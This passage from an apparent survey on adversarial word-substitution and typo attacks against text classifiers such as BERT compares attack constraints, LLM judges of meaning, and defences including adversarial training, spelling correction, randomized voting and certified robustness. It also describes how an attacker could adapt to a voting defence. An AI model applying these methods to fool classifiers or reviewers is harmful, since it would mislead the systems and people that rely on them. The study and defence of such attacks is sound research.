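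(The paper gives 14.8% for MultiNLI in one place and 14.3% in another.)

The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 still in place. The grammar checker blocked almost nothing that the other two checks had let through, as expected if it misses most wrong verb forms.

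### What the strict thresholds keep and what they discard

Chiang and Lee found that many of the swaps TFAdjusted still makes only change the form of a word, often ungrammatically. In one news item, "Chavez Recall Vote" became "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". Their measurements show that such swaps pass the checks because word similarity ranks other forms of a word above true synonyms, the sentence encoder scores them higher than any other replacement, and LanguageTool often misses them. TFAdjusted's reported rate of zero new grammatical errors therefore means only that LanguageTool found none.

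These texts still reveal real errors by the classifier. When TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT's answer went from negative to positive, although the sentence was still plainly negative. Chiang and Lee accept that such examples show a weakness to changes in word endings, but they object that a synonym attack should find synonyms.

Hauser and colleagues argue instead that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. Morris's team chose the values at which readers, on average, agreed that a swap preserved meaning. But readers also accepted some swaps with lower scores, and TFAdjusted rejects all of those. Its low success rate could therefore understate how many valid adversarial examples exist.

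In Hauser's survey, the chance that readers would accept a swap rose with both word similarity and USE similarity. Chiang and Lee's results seem to conflict with this because the two studies compared different things. Hauser's 400 swaps came from four attacks and included many unrelated words, which similarity scores do filter out. Chiang and Lee tested whether the scores can separate a good synonym from a word that is close to it but wrong, and found that they mostly cannot.

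The conclusion that BERT is fairly robust doesn't depend on the strictest thresholds. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with milder ones, always comparing with the original text:

| Word similarity | Sentence similarity (USE) | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

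Yelp reviews were still fairly easy to attack at the looser settings. But when the minimum word similarity was 0.8, well below Morris's limit, the attack failed on about nine texts in ten.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Researchers still use embedding similarity scores as proof that an attack preserves meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. It reports similarities of 0.989 for TextFooler's edits and 0.983 for BERT-Attack's, and concludes that most of the changes preserve the original meaning. Scores that high are weak evidence of preserved meaning when the original and edited texts share most of their words.

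A more recent attack scored much worse with human judges than on the automatic measures. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) fills gaps with a language model's predictions and can delete words. Human judges found that 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% made no sense. The sample came from a single dataset, and nearly all of it targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

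Some researchers now give the job to a large language model, which can read both versions and answer a direct question about them. The usual measure of how well such a judge agrees with people is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

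*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether altered texts were equivalent to the originals. On 150 random examples, the model's kappa was 0.680 with one human annotator and 0.639 with another. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634, so the model agreed with each of them about as well as they did with each other. This is much better evidence than anyone has produced for USE, although the annotators often disagreed, so their judgments are not a very firm standard.

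High agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that an automatic judge catches failures when there are few failures to catch. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o rated paraphrases on a five-point scale and matched the rounded average of three human ratings 83.3% of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.678, compared with 0.714 among the human raters. But GPT-4o found only five failures in 2,400 paraphrases, so a judge that approved everything would have differed from it on only those five. The paraphrases are also much less likely to change the meaning than a word-swapping attack is, so the test can't show how reliably GPT-4o would catch "wonderful" turning into "dreadful".

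Researchers still use label consistency as a test of meaning. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a word-substitution attack, had GPT-4o judge whether altered texts were fluent and consistent with their original labels, and treats the consistency rate as evidence that the meaning survived. For HQA-Attack, an earlier method, GPT-4o rated 62% to 93% of the texts as consistent, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 50% as fluent.

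A language model used as a constraint inside an attack, and not just to judge the results, has the same weakness as USE. The search would try many versions of a text and keep those that fool the classifier and pass the language model's check, including any that it passes wrongly. A kappa measured on a random sample of finished texts doesn't show how often a search could find such errors.

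## Defences and what they guarantee

Even strictly constrained attacks expose some real faults, such as a BERT classifier that changes its prediction when "film" becomes "films". Adversarial training is the most direct fix, but early tests against word swaps gave conflicting results.

### Training on adversarial examples

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the texts that fooled BERT, and retrained BERT from scratch. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 texts from their genetic attack to the IMDB training set. The retrained model classified nearly all of the added texts correctly but was no better at resisting the attack on test reviews.

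Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. The team trained five BERT models with each set and five without adversarial examples, then attacked all 15. Neither set significantly changed robustness, and TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences. Results varied widely between random starting points, and even between passes through the same training data. Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin's team trained only one model on each set and saw robustness increase by chance.

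Training on many more adversarial examples can help, but not reliably. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT with 103,026 TextFooler examples for AG News, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 56.20%. On Yelp, with 179,335 examples, the rate rose slightly, from 90.47% to 95.12%. They guess that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that TextFooler changes little in each one, which makes the examples weak training material. Generating fresh examples throughout training worked better, with success rates of 34.54% on AG News and 59.52% on Yelp, but it took 160 hours on AG News, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training.

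A lower success rate is also weak evidence of robustness to attacks that nobody ran. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network on HotFlip's output. The attacker could make up to three typos in a film-review sentence, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. When HotFlip chose the typos, the network classified 74.9% of sentences correctly, compared with 36.5% for an ordinarily trained one. The sentences were short enough to test every combination of typos, up to 1.4 million per sentence, and the network classified only 25.8% of sentences correctly under all combinations. HotFlip's own adversarial training had similarly failed against a stronger search.

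### Correcting the spelling first

When an attack misspells a word, the defender can try to restore the original. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a separate word recogniser in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first and last letters and counts of the letters in between, so scrambling the middle of a word does not change its representation. A bidirectional LSTM uses these representations to predict the correct word at each position. The recogniser is trained on film reviews that a program has misspelled.

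The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sometimes outputs "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling these outputs. The attack tried every possible edit, but only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%.

| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
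|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the word as it is | 10.2% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Use a second recogniser that knows 78,000 words | 6.9% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace the word with "a" | 10.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training reached only 47.0% and 20.2%. Surprisingly, the least accurate recogniser in the table gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of a sentence's altered versions that still give the classifier distinct inputs after correction. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser left unknown words unchanged and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". Replacing every unknown word with the same word leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs to search through.

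Replacing unknown words lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points, to 88.3%. Its accuracy at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names.

### One code for many spellings

Jones, Jia and colleagues took the idea of low sensitivity further in *Robust Encodings* (2020). Their attacker may put one typo in every word, so "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. Under such an attack, BERT with Pruthi's recogniser averaged 35.3% accuracy across six tasks, even though the search tried only a tiny fraction of the versions.

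Jones and colleagues sort the 100,000 most common words into groups and replace each word with a code, the most common member of its group. A typo gets the code of the most common word it could have come from. If all the misspelled versions of a sentence get the same code as the original, typos can't change the classifier's prediction. If they get a handful of different codes, a program can test every one. On SST-2, 66% of sentences had a single code for all their versions. Jones and colleagues can therefore calculate the exact accuracy under the worst typos of this kind, which is 71.3% on average.

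Choosing the groups is difficult. "Aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "abet", so complete safety requires one code for both. "Abet" also shares a typo with "about", so "about" must join the same group even though it shares no typo with "at". Jones and colleagues therefore let some words that share typos have different codes, if merging them would make two common words indistinguishable. Even so, average accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. On MultiNLI it fell by more than 15 points, perhaps because entailment can depend on any word in the sentence.

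Chains of this kind are much worse for synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect of giving every word the same code as its neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and as their neighbours in turn. This would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Random swaps and a vote

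Hauser and colleagues kept the words distinct and made the classifier used to swaps. Their defence has two steps.

During training, the program uses the gradient to select the most important words, up to 40% of the words in each text. It replaces each with a random word whose counter-fitted similarity to the original is above 0.5, favouring less similar words because attacks also favour them. The classifier then trains on both the original and altered texts. To classify a new text, the program makes eight copies, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (leaving stop words unchanged), adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and returns the class with the highest total.

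| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered AG News | TextFooler's success, AG News | TextFooler's success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Training step only | 94.82% | 52.37% | 29.79% |
| Voting step only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 6.07% |
| Both | 93.84% | 3.93% | 4.37% |

The vote probably works because TextFooler tends to replace common words with rare ones. On AG News, the median word it removed occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. Random swaps are likely to replace some of these rare words with more common ones.

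However, the 3.93% comes from a test in which TextFooler attacked the classifier without the vote, and the vote then corrected most of the finished texts. It does not measure how often an attack on the complete defence would succeed. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system. They expect the attack to remain difficult because random copies make it hard to tell which swaps help, but they did not test this.

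An attacker who knows the defence could adapt by submitting the same text $k$ times and averaging the answers. This reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so 25 submissions would cut it to a fifth. The attacker could also train a similar classifier and practise on its averaged scores, or use words below the 0.5 threshold, which the defence was not trained on. These measures make the attack take more work, but the defence does not rule them out. The measured rate of 3.93% is for an attacker who ignores the vote, and nobody has measured the rate for one who adapts.

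### Bounding every combination of swaps

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular text can alter the classifier's answer. Jia and colleagues fix a list of allowed substitutes for each word in advance. An IMDB review then has a median of $10^{31}$ versions, far too many to test. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for every number inside the network that must contain its value whichever substitutes the attacker picks:

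1. For each coordinate of a word's vector, take the smallest and largest values among the allowed words.
2. Carry the ranges through each layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of inputs with positive weights and the high end of inputs with negative weights. The highest possible value does the reverse.
3. At the output, check whether the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

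Take an invented classifier that reads one word and answers "positive" if its score is above zero. The word is "good", and the list also allows "fine" and "decent". Each word has a vector of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network computes two intermediate values and subtracts one from the other:

| Quantity | good | fine | decent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
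| $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| $h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score $=h_1-h_2$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

The score can't fall below 1, so the answer is certified. The true minimum is 2, but the calculated minimum is lower because it combines an $h_1$ that needs $x_2=1$ with an $h_2$ that needs $x_2=2$. The method never certifies an unsafe text, but it can fail to certify a safe one. For example, if "positive" required a score above 1.5, all three words would pass, but the ranges could not prove it.

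The method saves computation on longer texts. A text of twenty words with three options each has about 3.5 billion versions, but the method still computes only one range for each number in the network.

In an ordinary network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep them narrow, by minimising

$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{ordinary loss}+\kappa\times\text{highest possible loss}$$

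where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. Their convolutional network was then provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of IMDB reviews. The genetic attack lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so the true figure lies between the two. An ordinarily trained network scored 7.9% under the same attack. The price was a fall in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to typos. Because an attacker limited to three typos can't change every letter at once, they started with a tighter region than one that gives each letter a separate range. They took all the one-typo versions of a sentence and the points between them, then stretched that region threefold away from the original. Their network passed the exhaustive test on 73.1% of sentences, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared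 with 79.8% after ordinary training.

Both teams used small networks. The ranges widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to use on BERT.

### A vote with a proof

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) avoid the problem of depth by using only the network's outputs. Their classifier takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, as Hauser's later defence does, but they also prove a limit on how far an attacker can shift the vote.

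Each word $x$ has a set $P_x$ of up to 100 similar words, and every copy draws its replacement from that set with equal probability. If the attacker changes $x$ to a synonym $x'$, the copies draw from $P_{x'}$ instead. The more the two sets overlap, the less the swap matters. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of $P_x$ that also belongs to the set of any allowed synonym. However many words the attacker swaps, the vote share of each class can then change by at most

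$$q_X=1-\prod_x q_x$$

and the answer is safe if the winner leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. Suppose a text has ten replaceable words and the vote is 85% to 15%, a lead of 0.70. If every overlap is 0.99, $q_X$ is about 0.10 and the required lead is about 0.19, so the text gets a certificate. With overlaps of 0.95, the required lead is about 0.80 and the text does not get one.

Larger sets overlap more but blur more distinctions. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

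| Largest set size | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.92%, but still well above the 14.00% from interval bounds. The program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so each certificate holds at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

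Later work changed how the copies are made. *Text-CRS* (2023) makes nearer synonyms more likely, on the grounds that "excellent" and "admirable" are not equally close to "good". Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. The 2022 study on causal intervention reports 76.45% on IMDB, higher than all the methods it tested against, including SAFER, but Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35% for SAFER.

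### What the certificate covers

For a text $X$ with correct label $y$, the guarantee is

$$f(X')=y\quad\text{for every } X' \text{ in } S_X$$

where $S_X$ contains every text that swaps from the fixed list can produce. No search, however clever, can find a combination from the list that changes the answer.

Ye and colleagues' guarantee does not cover words outside their substitution list, inserted words or misspellings. The list requires a counter-fitted similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's released program accepts 0.5, so an unmodified TextFooler could still succeed against a certified text. Ye and colleagues left attacks from outside the list to future work.

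The proof also does not show that the listed swaps preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues based their list on the genetic attack's substitutes, which Morris's readers were slightly inclined to reject. One of the swaps Jia and colleagues give as an example changes "best" to "better", which probably leaves a film review's label unchanged. In entailment, however, a bad list can make the certificate guarantee an error. If the list allows "girl" to replace "kid", the classifier must keep its answer even when the swap has changed the correct one.

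### Certificates for edits and for large language models

Certificates against misspellings also have to allow for insertions and deletions, which shift every later letter. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the voting method to substitutions, insertions and deletions, and shows that for a given number of edits its bound is weakest when all of them are substitutions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* trains a convolutional classifier so that each edit can change its output by only a limited amount. One run of the classifier is then enough to calculate how many edits a text can withstand. This is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, but the certified accuracies on AG News were low.

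*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) continue the work on word substitution. Voting is more practical for large language models because it needs only the model's answers, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for this reason. The paper also notes that an earlier defence, which alters characters at random, gives no certificate for any particular input.

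Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, designed a certificate for language models used as classifiers. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The program then makes many copies, keeps $s$ of the $n$ remaining words in each, and replaces the others with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and lets the language model vote on the rest. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

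$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}$$

and the certificate requires a lead of more than $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how stable the synonym replacement is. With 20 words, 5 of them kept, and $\gamma=1$, one changed word requires a lead of 0.50 and two require about 0.89. Three would require more than 1, which is impossible. A smaller $\gamma$ allows more changes, but the guarantee is then only as sound as the value chosen for $\gamma$.

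The formula assumes that a changed word can't affect a copy that doesn't keep it. But the copy replaces that word with one of its synonyms, so the attacker's choice can still influence the copy. The assumption would hold if the copy left a blank instead. The certificate also applies to the shortened text, and a swap could change which words remain after shortening. Every answer requires many copies. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by taking synonyms from WordNet and word embeddings, but the language model still has to classify the copies one by one.

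One type of certificate covers changes to a limited number of words, whatever the replacements. It therefore covers words outside any synonym list, but it also covers changing "good" to "bad". If a sentiment classifier labels "The film is good" positive and has a certificate for one changed word on that sentence, it must also label "The film is bad" positive.
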